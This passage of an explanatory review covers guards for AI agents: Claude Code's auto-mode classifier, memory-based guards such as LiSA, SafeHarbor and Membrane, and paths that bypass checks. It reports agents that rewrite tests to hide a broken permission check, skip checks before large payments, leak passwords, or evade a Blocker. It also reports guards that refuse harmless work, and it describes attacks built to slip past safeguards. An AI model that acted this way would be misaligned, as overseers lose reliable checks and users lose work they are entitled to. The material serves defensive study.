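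Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions. The attack success rate was 0% against three Claude models in auto mode and 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But the Claude models' average was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in this test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would protect an agent that had fallen for an attack.

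Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The strongest evidence is the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier caught far more planted commands than people did.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions.

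Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand, and in March it said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Both statements are consistent with its claim about manual review, because the tests compared the classifier with people working through many routine prompts, not with an engineer who carefully examines one change to a live database and knows what depends on it.

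Claude Code lets users combine model and human approval. A team can leave auto mode on for ordinary work and write an "ask" rule for its deployment command, so that a person is still prompted before it runs. But the rule matches the command as written. If the agent starts the same deployment through a script with a different name, the rule may not apply, and the classifier decides instead.

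## How does a guard learn safety boundaries from past cases?

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode applies rules that Anthropic and the user wrote in advance. If it wrongly blocks an upload, it may well block the same upload again unless somebody edits the rules. A guard with a safety memory instead judges a new action by consulting past cases, or rules drawn from them. The aim is to learn the safety boundary, the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions in a given context, from examples instead of a complete written policy.

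### Learning from a person's interventions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried an early form of this idea on three Atari games. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent normally has to cause an accident before it can learn to avoid one, so the researchers had a person block the accidents.

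The researchers first defined a "catastrophe" for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the person blocked it, a safe move replaced it and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded every game state, the proposed move and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict the person's decisions, and it took over from the person.

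In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed more badly. The agent could replay the first level by dying at the right moment, which earned more points than playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that probably looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the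 death rate fell by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much of a person's time the method takes:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person needs to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

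### The cycle of a safety memory

Newer guards need fewer examples because a language model can write a general rule after a single case. They keep these rules outside the model, usually as text, so a developer can read or delete one without retraining anything. The memory goes through a cycle of five steps:

1. *Record.* The software saves an action, its context and a verdict. For example, a robot switched on a microwave with a fork inside, sparks flew, and the verdict is "dangerous".
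2. *Generalise.* A model turns the case into something that applies more widely, such as a rule about metal.
3. *Store.* The software files the rule under the action or situation it concerns.
4. *Retrieve.* When the agent proposes a new action, the guard looks up the most similar entries, as RoboSafe does, and adds them to its model's prompt.
5. *Revise or delete.* As new cases confirm or contradict an entry, the software rewords it, merges it with others or removes it.

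The last step matters because a correct lesson can become wrong later. *MemGuard* (2026), which covers agent memory in general, gives the example of a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table. If someone later sorts the table differently, the agent edits the wrong row. *MemGuard* therefore argues that uncertain entries should stay provisional and that software should archive outdated ones.

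### One fork, three possible rules

Generalising is the hardest step. The robot could draw at least three rules from the accident with the fork, and they give different answers in later cases:

| Rule | The same fork | Only soup | A steel spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the microwave | Blocks | Blocks (false alarm) | Blocks |
| Never heat this fork | Blocks | Allows | Allows (miss) |
| Never run the microwave with metal inside | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

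The accident alone can't distinguish the three rules because it fits all of them. The soup shows that the first rule is too broad, and the spoon shows that the second is too narrow. A memory therefore needs harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. Even the third rule has exceptions, since some microwaves come with a metal rack that is safe to use.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between broad and narrow entries by comparing a memory of broad rules with a memory of individual corrected cases. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse" verdicts. With correct feedback, the broad rules scored 0.936 and the individual cases 0.891. When 20% of the feedback was wrong, the broad rules fell to 0.857 and the individual cases to 0.863. A wrong report can affect many later decisions if it becomes a broad rule, but mostly affects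 similar situations if it is stored as a single case.

### Checklists, exemptions and pairs

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores a checklist for each kind of action. Suppose an agent proposes to move a file. A language model retrieves the checks stored for similar actions, rewords them, merges duplicates and adds new ones, such as whether the target folder already contains a file with that name. A second copy of the model then goes through the list. It can run a tool to look in the folder, and can delete any check it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. The system then saves the revised list to memory.

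*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules are written before the guard goes into use, with an exemption for each prohibition. The developers started with 4,956 harmful examples and 13,793 harmless ones from an existing dataset. They had a language model disguise the harmful requests, for example by splitting them into innocent-looking steps or presenting them as urgent debugging. For each harmful example, the software finds the three most similar harmless ones, and a model writes a prohibition and an exemption that covers those three.

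SafeHarbor arranges these pairs in a tree, with broad types of risk at the top and specific attack patterns at the bottom. When the guard receives a request, it picks the most similar groups and then the best match in each. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the tree with a flat list cut refusals of harmful requests from 89.2% to 48.9% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 9.1% to 37.3%.

The tree may not grow the way its developers intended. A new example gets its own place in a group if it raises the group's *entropy* enough, which the developers take as a sign that the example is unusual. But their formula gives more weight to examples closer to the group's centre, so it appears to favour familiar examples over unusual ones. A group of four equally weighted examples has an entropy of 2 bits. If the centre barely moves, adding a fifth example with the same weight raises the entropy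 by 0.32 bits, while adding one farther from the centre, with a quarter of that weight, raises it by only 0.21 bits.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also stores both sides of the boundary, but its guard can keep learning while in use. Each entry describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking a request, and similar requests that the guard should allow. One entry blocks requests posing as fiction or research that seek operational details about weapons, but allows a request to brainstorm safety protocols. Because entries are organised by strategy instead of topic, an entry about fictional framing can also help the guard judge a request about drugs.

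Membrane learns from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The guard made a mistake if it allowed the harmful request or refused the harmless one. A model decides whether to create, update or delete a memory entry, or do nothing, and another model call writes the entry's text. Ordinary code then rejects duplicates and entries in the wrong format.

In both systems, the harmless side of the entries prevents many false alarms but also makes the guard miss some harmful requests. Without exemptions, SafeHarbor refused 25.0% of harmless requests instead of 9.1%, but also refused 5.1 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Without its paired criteria, Membrane refused 20.5% of harmless tasks instead of 6.3%, but admitted 6.5 percentage points fewer attacks.

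### Broad rules with local exceptions

LiSA's guard is a fixed language model that allows or refuses each request. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns reports of the guard's mistakes into at most three broad rules, such as that people in confidential roles may share information that is already public. LiSA writes exceptions only where the evidence conflicts.

The software also groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both "allow" and "refuse" verdicts. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but they may not share a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need them. For each mixed group, the software writes narrow *local rules* that describe what separates the allowed cases from the refused ones.

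Kim and colleagues show why it makes sense to concentrate on mixed groups. If a broad rule covers a share *P* of all cases, and a share η of those cases should be refused, exceptions can correct at most

*P* × min(η, 1 − η)

of all decisions. If the rule covers 10% of cases and three in ten of them go the other way, the most that exceptions can gain is 3 percentage points. If all the cases under the rule have the same verdict, there is nothing to gain.

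The local rules account for much of LiSA's advantage. Without them, its macro-F1 falls from 0.962 to 0.931. LiSA also rebuilds its memory at each update instead of only adding to it. It merges broad rules that have similar wording and rewrites the local rules using all the cases so far.

### A robot's record of broken vases

*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, describes a safety memory for robots. The robot stores *episodes*, each consisting of a command, the scene and the harm that followed. One episode records that pushing a vase broke it. When several episodes have something in common, the system condenses them into a rule, such as blocking any push against a fragile object. Over 200 interactions, it condensed 78 episodes into 12 rules.

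When the robot later proposed pushing a glass vase, the guard found a stored case with a similarity of 0.91 and blocked the command. The robot's model then planned a route around the vase. A guard can block many commands without lowering task success much because the robot often has another way to reach its goal.

### How well the memories work

The five systems differ in what they learn from and in how their developers tested them:

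| System | Source of feedback | Test | Safety result | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The guard's own models | Safe-OS: attacks on an agent that operates a computer | 0–5% of attacks succeeded, depending on type | 4.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| SafeHarbor, with GPT-4o | Labels in a dataset | AgentHarm: harmful tasks for agents, with harmless counterparts | 93.2% of harmful requests refused | 25.0% refused |
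| Membrane, with Qwen3-8B | Labelled pairs of requests | AgentHarm, disguised with six attack methods | 0.9–53.2% of harmful tasks admitted, depending on method | 7.4–14.0% refused |
| LiSA, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simulated reports of its own mistakes | Two sets of privacy decisions, and AgentHarm | Macro-F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.962 | Included in macro-F1 |
| Robot memory | Recorded violations, starting with ten | 50 robot scenarios | Safe in 94%, compared with 52% without a guard (preliminary) | 3% false alarms; task success 97%, compared with 98% |

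Membrane's miss rates can't be compared directly with SafeHarbor's because Membrane's developers disguised the harmful tasks with attack methods designed to get past safeguards. SafeHarbor's 25.0% also looks better beside GPT-4o alone, which refused 50.0% of the harmless requests and only 58.0% of the harmful ones. With GPT-5, a newer model, SafeHarbor raised refusals from 69.3% to 84.9% for harmful requests and from 2.8% to 5.6% for harmless ones.

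AGrail performed worse in tests by other researchers. Choi and colleagues found that it refused 28% to 32% of harmless tasks and let through 27% to 56% of harmful ones. In LiSA's tests, it raised macro-F1 only from 0.818 to 0.857. These tests used different tasks and models from AGrail's own evaluation, and Luo and colleagues had already found that the guard depends on a strong model. With GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy averaged 72.8% and varied by about eight points depending on the order of the cases.

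AGrail's score depends on the underlying model as well as the memory. On a set of rules for web tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AGrail's method but no memory was 95.6% accurate. A memory built from separate training cases raised this to 96.5%. The improvement was larger on types of website absent from the training cases, from 89.7% to 93.9%.

The robot's result is the least certain. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. If the robot ran each of the 50 scenarios once, the 95% confidence interval for the safe share would be about 84% to 98%. Even the low end is far above 52%, and it is also above the 78% that a fixed set of rules reached. But the gain depends on how closely the scenarios resemble the violations already in memory, and a robot in a new home may face quite different situations.

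SafeHarbor and Membrane also check less than a guard on individual actions would, because they judge the user's request before the agent starts work. For example, either guard would probably allow the harmless request "Clean up old branches" and would not then check a command that deletes a colleague's work.

### Four confirmations or twenty

A broad rule can do harm if the guard relies on it too soon, so LiSA counts how often feedback has confirmed or contradicted each rule. A rule confirmed once and a rule confirmed twenty times both have a 100% success rate if neither has been contradicted, but there is much more evidence for the second.

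To take account of this, Kim and colleagues estimate the probability θ that a rule will be right in a new case. They start with a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. After *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions, the possible values follow a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. LiSA takes the lower 5% point of that distribution, so there is a 95% probability that θ is higher. If nothing has contradicted the rule, this lower bound is:

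0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

The guard uses a broad rule only if the bound is at least 0.55.

| Confirmations, no contradictions | Raw success rate | Lower bound | Does the guard use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.224 | No |
| 4 | 100% | 0.549 | No, by a hair |
| 5 | 100% | 0.607 | Yes |
| 20 | 100% | 0.867 | Yes |

The lower bound is safer than the raw success rate because useless rules can easily start with a perfect record. Imagine 100 rules that are each right only half the time. After one test, about 50 of them have a perfect record, and a guard that went by the raw success rate would use them all. About six still have a perfect record after four tests, and about three after five. After twenty tests, almost certainly none do.

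A contradiction raises the requirement. A rule with one contradiction needs seven confirmations to pass, and a rule with five needs about fifteen.

In LiSA's tests, the lower bound made little difference when the feedback was correct, raising macro-F1 from 0.959 to 0.962. When 20% of the reports had the wrong verdict, LiSA scored 0.854 with no test of its rules, 0.883 with a test based on the raw success rate and 0.917 with the lower bound.

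The threshold of 0.55 is still low for dangerous actions. It ensures only a 95% probability that the rule is right at least 55% of the time, although the average estimate after five confirmations without a contradiction is 6/7, or about 86%. To be 95% confident that a rule is right at least 95% of the time, the guard would need 58 such confirmations. Kim and colleagues present 0.55 as a starting point, and an operator can set a stricter threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

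The calculation also assumes that each confirmation is a separate test of the rule, but when LiSA writes a new rule, it counts every report from that day that shares the rule's verdict. Suppose a day's five reports all say "refuse", but one is about a microwave and four are about emails. A new rule about microwaves would start with five confirmations and pass the threshold, though only one report was about a microwave. When LiSA merges similar rules, it adds up their counts, so the same report could also count twice.

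### Who says the case was dangerous?

All these methods depend on correct verdicts. AGrail gets no outside verdicts, because the model that applies the checks also decides which to keep. In one experiment, its memory started with irrelevant checks and settled close to the right ones after about four rounds. But the models could see the written rule, so the experiment shows that AGrail can discard irrelevant checks, not that it can discover a hazard nobody has described.

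A second model can supply the verdicts instead. While Membrane learned during use, a reviewer from a different model family judged each interaction. Replacing the reviewer's verdicts with the correct labels changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots. This is encouraging, but it is easier to tell from the text whether a request is harmful than whether a colleague still needs a branch.

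User reports contain information that a reviewer lacks, but they may be skewed toward false alarms. A user whose upload is blocked notices at once and has a reason to complain, but a user may never find out that the guard let an agent send private data to the wrong person. A memory built from these reports would then make the guard more permissive.

A confidence bound does not correct systematic errors. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of the planted commands. If a guard counted such approvals as evidence for a rule that allows the command, the rule would have about 17 confirmations and 3 contradictions after 20 prompts. Its lower bound would be about 0.67, comfortably above LiSA's threshold, even though the command is dangerous every time. LiSA's noise test flipped verdicts at random, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real use may be systematic.

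*SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system that updates an agent and its guard together, has instructions meant to prevent some of these mistakes. The model that writes lessons must rely on official feedback and on what happened during the task. It must not assume that the guard was right because it intervened, or too strict because it blocked something. It must also never record a lesson that teaches the agent to get around a safeguard.

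### Hazards that match nothing stored

Even with perfect feedback, a memory helps only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the robot's memory contains accidents with forks, spoons and foil, and a resident asks it to heat a tightly closed jar. The jar could burst, but it contains no metal, so the most similar entry may be a bowl of soup that the robot heated safely.

When LiSA finds no relevant rule, it falls back on its original model's judgment, so the memory adds no protection then. *VEPA* (2026) describes a guard that stores its lessons as executable rules and checks new rules for conflicts with existing ones. The guard had the best F1 on all three benchmarks, but only for events that its current rules cover.

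Some lessons transfer from one attack method to another. When Choi and colleagues trained the guard Membrane on one method and tested it on another, it kept 88% of its F1 score on agent tasks. But transfer was weak for some attacks. In another test, they withheld each of the six methods in turn and trained the guard on the other five. With its memory frozen, the guard let through 73.9% of harmful tasks disguised by a persuasion method it had not encountered.

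After the guard learned from a stream of these attacks, the share fell to 34.5%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The guard improved only after some attacks had already succeeded. The attacks were also new disguises for familiar kinds of harm, which should be easier to recognise than new kinds.

The robot can learn from a single broken vase, but the vase has to break first. Waiting for an accident may be acceptable when the risk is a broken vase, but not when it is a house fire. Developers can reduce the number of first accidents by loading cases from elsewhere, as Zhao and colleagues did with ten violations and SafeHarbor's developers did with thousands of examples. This helps with hazards that somebody has already recorded.

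For the rest, Saunders and colleagues suggested that software detect unfamiliar situations and send those actions to a person before they run. In the microwave example, the robot could ask a person when a meal has low similarity to every stored case. But they point out that the detector must catch every new hazard. It could miss a jar of soup that closely resembles a bowl of soup, but if it flagged every small difference, the robot would ask about almost every meal.

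## How can stored experience make an agent less safe?

A guard that retrieves a memory entry that is wrong or comes from a different situation can do worse than if it had found nothing and relied on its ordinary judgment. The agent's own memory can mislead the agent in the same way.

An agent's *general memory*, which holds notes, past conversations and procedures that help it with later tasks, is separate from a guard's *safety memory*, which holds cases and rules for judging actions. Most experiments so far concern general memory, but they matter for guards too, because an agent with months of notes may propose more dangerous actions than it did when developers tested it. Also, a language model often writes the entries in both stores.

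### Does ordinary use make an agent less safe?

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent becomes less safe as it stores more harmless material, with no attacker involved.

Counting unsafe responses by date does not isolate the effect of memory, because the agent's tasks also change over time. The researchers ran email assistants on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated both for an assistant with memory and for one without. As Enron approached collapse, its mail became more frequent and more sensitive, so anyone counting violations by date would have mistaken the effect of these changes for an effect of memory.

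To isolate memory, the researchers build it from the first ℓ messages, freeze it, and give the assistant 40 test emails. They then repeat this with a longer stretch of messages and the same 40 emails. Each test email also goes to the same model without memory. A violation counts as *memory-induced* only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the assistant retrieved. If *U*(*x*, ℓ) is 1 when test email *x* meets all three conditions and 0 otherwise, the rate is:

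*q*(ℓ) = (1/40) · Σ *U*(*x*, ℓ)

Since the test emails stay the same, a change in the mail can't explain a rise in *q*.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mail and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the invented streams, designs that search the whole history reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that keeps only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower but also rose. Shuffling the messages changed some of the curves but left most of the upward trend, so the amount and content of the memory seem to matter more than its order.

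These rates are a poor estimate of how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose test emails on which at least one design had already failed. On randomly chosen emails, the trend was the same but the rates were lower.

The language model that judged the responses also overcounted violations. A person checked 161 of the violations it had attributed to memory and confirmed only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve equally and so can't create a trend. This isn't certain, because the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe responses written with memory and only 5% of those written without it. If its errors depend on whether there is a memory, they may also depend on how much there is. The Enron results are more convincing, because there the judge's verdicts matched the person's on about 99% of the responses written with memory.

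Some of the failures came from summaries. In one example, the memory contained two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a colleague £25,000. The software condensed them into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text.

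### From a health check to exposed passwords

The other half of the study concerns agents that work on a developer's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In the main example, a developer asks the agent to write a script that checks whether some services are running. The agent writes the script and saves a note on how to run the check. In a later session, the developer asks the agent to run the check. The agent finds its note and follows it, which exposes passwords.

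The agent's mistake was to repeat its old procedure without considering what the procedure would reveal. Neither request was hostile, and saving the note was reasonable.

To measure this, the researchers put unique fake passwords in the computer's configuration files. The agent could read those files, but it failed the test if a fake password appeared in its response, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls, so no judge was needed to score the results. The researchers ran 20 such workflows, and before each one they filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of routine, unrelated conversations with developers.

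The study tested four models, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. The violation rate rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. It rose most for Haiku and least for Opus. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. With 20 workflows, those rates are only two and six failures, so the fact that the rate rose in every combination is stronger evidence than the size of any one increase. No agent pointed out that it was exposing a password.

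Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A long memory may draw the model's attention away from safety instructions, and routine talk of configurations may make access to passwords seem normal. The experiment can't separate the two, because the added conversations were both long and about configurations. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help to tell them apart.

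### Misevolution

An agent can also draw bad lessons from its successes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful behavior. They studied changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow, and ran three experiments on memory.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. With an empty memory, it refused 99.4% of these requests. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A control with an equal amount of irrelevant text would show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long prompt about coding would have done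 so.

Another experiment used 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases when they had these histories in memory, and no model did so without them. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers invented the histories, the experiment doesn't measure how often real ones contain such patterns.

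The third experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. The agent's results were stable until round 60, when they dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is one simulation with ten test questions, but it suggests that a single stored entry can make an agent less safe, which happened gradually over thousands of messages in the email study. A month-old safety test may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's current behavior.

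### How a guard's own memory can fail

A guard can save wrong verdicts and reuse them. The clearest measurement of this problem comes from Kim and colleagues' tests of the guard LiSA, in which wrong labels on 10% of users' reports cancelled nearly half of the benefit of a store of broad rules, and wrong labels on 20% cancelled about two thirds. The guard still did better with its memory than without it, but the errors in these tests were random, and consistent errors could reverse that result.

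A guard may also treat one approval as standing permission. This error has been measured in agents' general memory rather than in guards. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. A model rated 599 of these notes and classed 93% as giving broader permission than the user had given.

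The agents next faced 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, each with a problem that a check would have revealed. In one, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both skipped the check in under 1% of runs.

Two errors contribute to this. First, the note can drop a condition, so that "don't ask during this clean-up" becomes "don't ask". An agent that follows such a note literally will later do harm whenever asking is necessary. Second, the agent can apply an accurate record too broadly. When the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the same two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs.

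None of these studies measured this error in a guard's safety memory, but it seems likely to occur there, because LiSA and similar guards also use a model to turn a few cases into a general rule. Anthropic also found that auto mode's classifier sometimes treats approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

A guard may also keep applying a rule after the situation that justified it has changed. Suppose a guard learns that it may allow the deletion of any branch whose name starts with "old-", because one developer made all of them. If a colleague starts to use the same prefix, the guard will let the agent delete the colleague's work. The evidence for this problem again comes from agents rather than guards. In the email study, an agent serving as a university assistant had a stored message that approved a student's graduation for December. When asked to check an application for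 May, it reused the old message and promised official confirmation within two business days.

Liang and colleagues measured a similar failure with software tests. In ten practice sessions, the program was correct and its test was out of date, so the agent rightly changed the test. The agent then worked on 50 programs in which the test was right and a safeguard was broken. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. In 33 of 60 runs on this program, agents with notes from the practice sessions changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with none of 15 runs without memory. In 30 of those 33 runs, the new test passed only if the fault was present, so it would fail if someone later repaired the permission check.

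The opposite problem is that accumulated prohibitions can block harmless work. Tests of two guards provide some evidence of this. SafeHarbor refused far more harmless requests when Liu and colleagues removed its exemptions, and Membrane refused more harmless tasks after it learned from a stream of new attacks. Neither test varied only the number of stored rules, so it is an inference that a longer list by itself makes a guard stricter.

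One bad experience may make a model too strict. Liang and colleagues had users describe harm they had suffered because someone approved poor work without checking it. With its notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A guard that stores a lesson after missing a serious hazard could overreact in the same way, though these tests concerned feedback on a user's work, not decisions about actions.

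Attackers can also corrupt either kind of memory on purpose, by planting false entries that the software later treats as trustworthy.

### Rules for writing, keeping and deleting entries

Each common countermeasure addresses a particular failure, but direct evidence is scarce.

| Countermeasure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | A wrong verdict spreads, or a rule loses its original limits | Indirect: original conversations often did less harm than notes |
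| Expiry | A rule outlives its situation | Indirect: a memory of recent messages only stayed safer |
| Human review of new rules | One approval becomes standing permission | No test found |
| Deletion | A bad entry remains in use | No separate test found |
| Re-running old cases | A new rule blocks harmless work or allows a known danger | No test found of its use to reject bad updates |

A source record states who gave a verdict, about which action and in what circumstances. LiSA keeps the origin of each rule and examples of it, so an operator who discovers a false report could trace and correct the rules that came from it. Keeping the user's exact words may also prevent some errors. On tasks with a single decision, notes led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to act unsafely 4 to 20 times as often as the original conversations did. But when the agent processed a batch of decisions that someone had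 already reviewed, the conversations did about as much harm as the notes, so a model may still misapply a source record.

*Expiry* removes an entry after a set time unless somebody renews it. The email assistant that kept only recent messages had the flattest curve, which suggests that discarding old material helps, but it also had less information of every kind. A guard that deleted every entry after a month would lose the warning that metal is dangerous in a microwave. It seems sensible to let permissions expire sooner than prohibitions, since an expired prohibition could lead to a fire and an expired permission only to an extra question.

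A person can review each proposed rule before it enters the memory. LiSA writes at most three broad rules a day, so reviewing them should cause much less fatigue than constant approval prompts. But reading the rules may not be enough, because in the study by Liang and colleagues, the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. A reviewer should therefore also see how the guard uses the rule in a few new cases, including some that the rule should not cover.

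Instructions to the model that writes the entries can prevent some errors before review. *SafeCoEvo* requires its model to trace each lesson to the most specific cause that the evidence supports, and to distinguish a safety block from an ordinary fault such as a timeout. The lesson "try another way to upload the file" is useful after a timeout, but if a guard blocked the upload, it would teach the agent to get around the guard.

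The software can also keep a doubtful lesson provisional, as *MemGuard* recommends. In the paper's example of the agent that edited the wrong table row, the software withheld the lesson from later tasks, and the agent instead got advice to check the row's identifier before editing. This is only one worked example, and it comes from an agent's general memory.

Once somebody knows that an entry is bad, the remedy is to delete it, and Membrane can delete an entry that has misled its guard. But deleting a rule after one mistake can go too far. A rule that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 independent uses, so this policy would soon remove many good rules. LiSA's confidence test is less strict, because a contradiction only lowers confidence in the rule. *MemAudit* (2026), which describes a method for finding corrupted entries after an agent has done harm, warns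 that such tools could also erase harmless but unusual memories. The tools also can't repair damage that nobody has noticed.

The last countermeasure is to keep a set of old cases with known verdicts and run the guard on all of them after every change. If a new rule about metal makes the guard block a bowl of soup, the operator can reject the rule before it affects anyone. Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on a fixed set of cases after each daily update, but they used the results to measure its progress, not to reject updates. The sudden change at round 60 in the refund experiment is a good reason to run the tests after each change instead of once a month. The set needs harmless cases as well as dangerous ones, and it can't reveal errors in situations it doesn't include.

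Shao and colleagues tested an instruction for agents' general memory, telling them to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the invented histories, the average share of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved entries before the model responds. It caught 97% of the memory-induced violations in the medical data and 98% in the registrar data. Judging by its other scores, only about half of its medical alarms and two in five of its registrar alarms were correct. When the monitor raises an alarm, the software can remove the suspect entries or have the model respond without memory. A false alarm then deprives the agent of some useful information but does not block its work. The researchers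 measured only the monitor's predictions and did not test how well the agents would work with these interventions.

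## How much do the checks catch together?

Every check described so far misses some dangerous actions, so using several makes sense. But their catch rates can't be added together, because some actions never reach a check and two checks may miss the same actions.

### Actions that never reach a check

A guard that checks every request to an agent's file tool won't catch a file deletion the agent makes with a Python script, because the script doesn't go through that tool.

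guardscope, the framework by Toyoda and colleagues, measures such gaps. It lists 15 paths by which a model's output can affect a computer. On one path, the harness sends a request to a tool on another server. On others, it starts a program that keeps running after the tool call has ended, or gives a job to a scheduler that runs it later. guardscope also defines eight set-ups, from no guard at all to a guard in the kernel.

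To test a set-up, guardscope makes a harness carry out a fixed series of 15 actions without a language model, so every run contains the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. The software compares that record with the guard's log and classifies each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something else, such as a network filter. Before each run, the guard must refuse one forbidden action, because a guard that hadn't started properly would seem to have poor coverage.

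Toyoda and colleagues tested two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, with guards that included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. By their analysis, a guard that checks only web requests to outside tools covers one path, a guard in the harness covers five, and a guard in the kernel could cover at least 13. Five paths bypass every guard outside the kernel, so combining those guards still leaves these five unchecked.

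In the test runs, one guard in the harness and another in front of the outside tools checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, ran unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though this combines results from separate runs.

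The 15 actions are a test series, not a sample of an agent's work, so 7 out of 15 isn't an estimate of the checks' coverage in ordinary use. The actions also use only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 paths come only from analysis. The list gives Claude Code's built-in file edits as an example of a path that bypasses guards in the harness, which is debatable because a PreToolUse check can block such an edit.

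Coverage limits what even an excellent check can achieve. If a share *k* of dangerous actions reaches a check, and the check catches a share *r* of those, the share that gets through is:

1 − *k* · *r*

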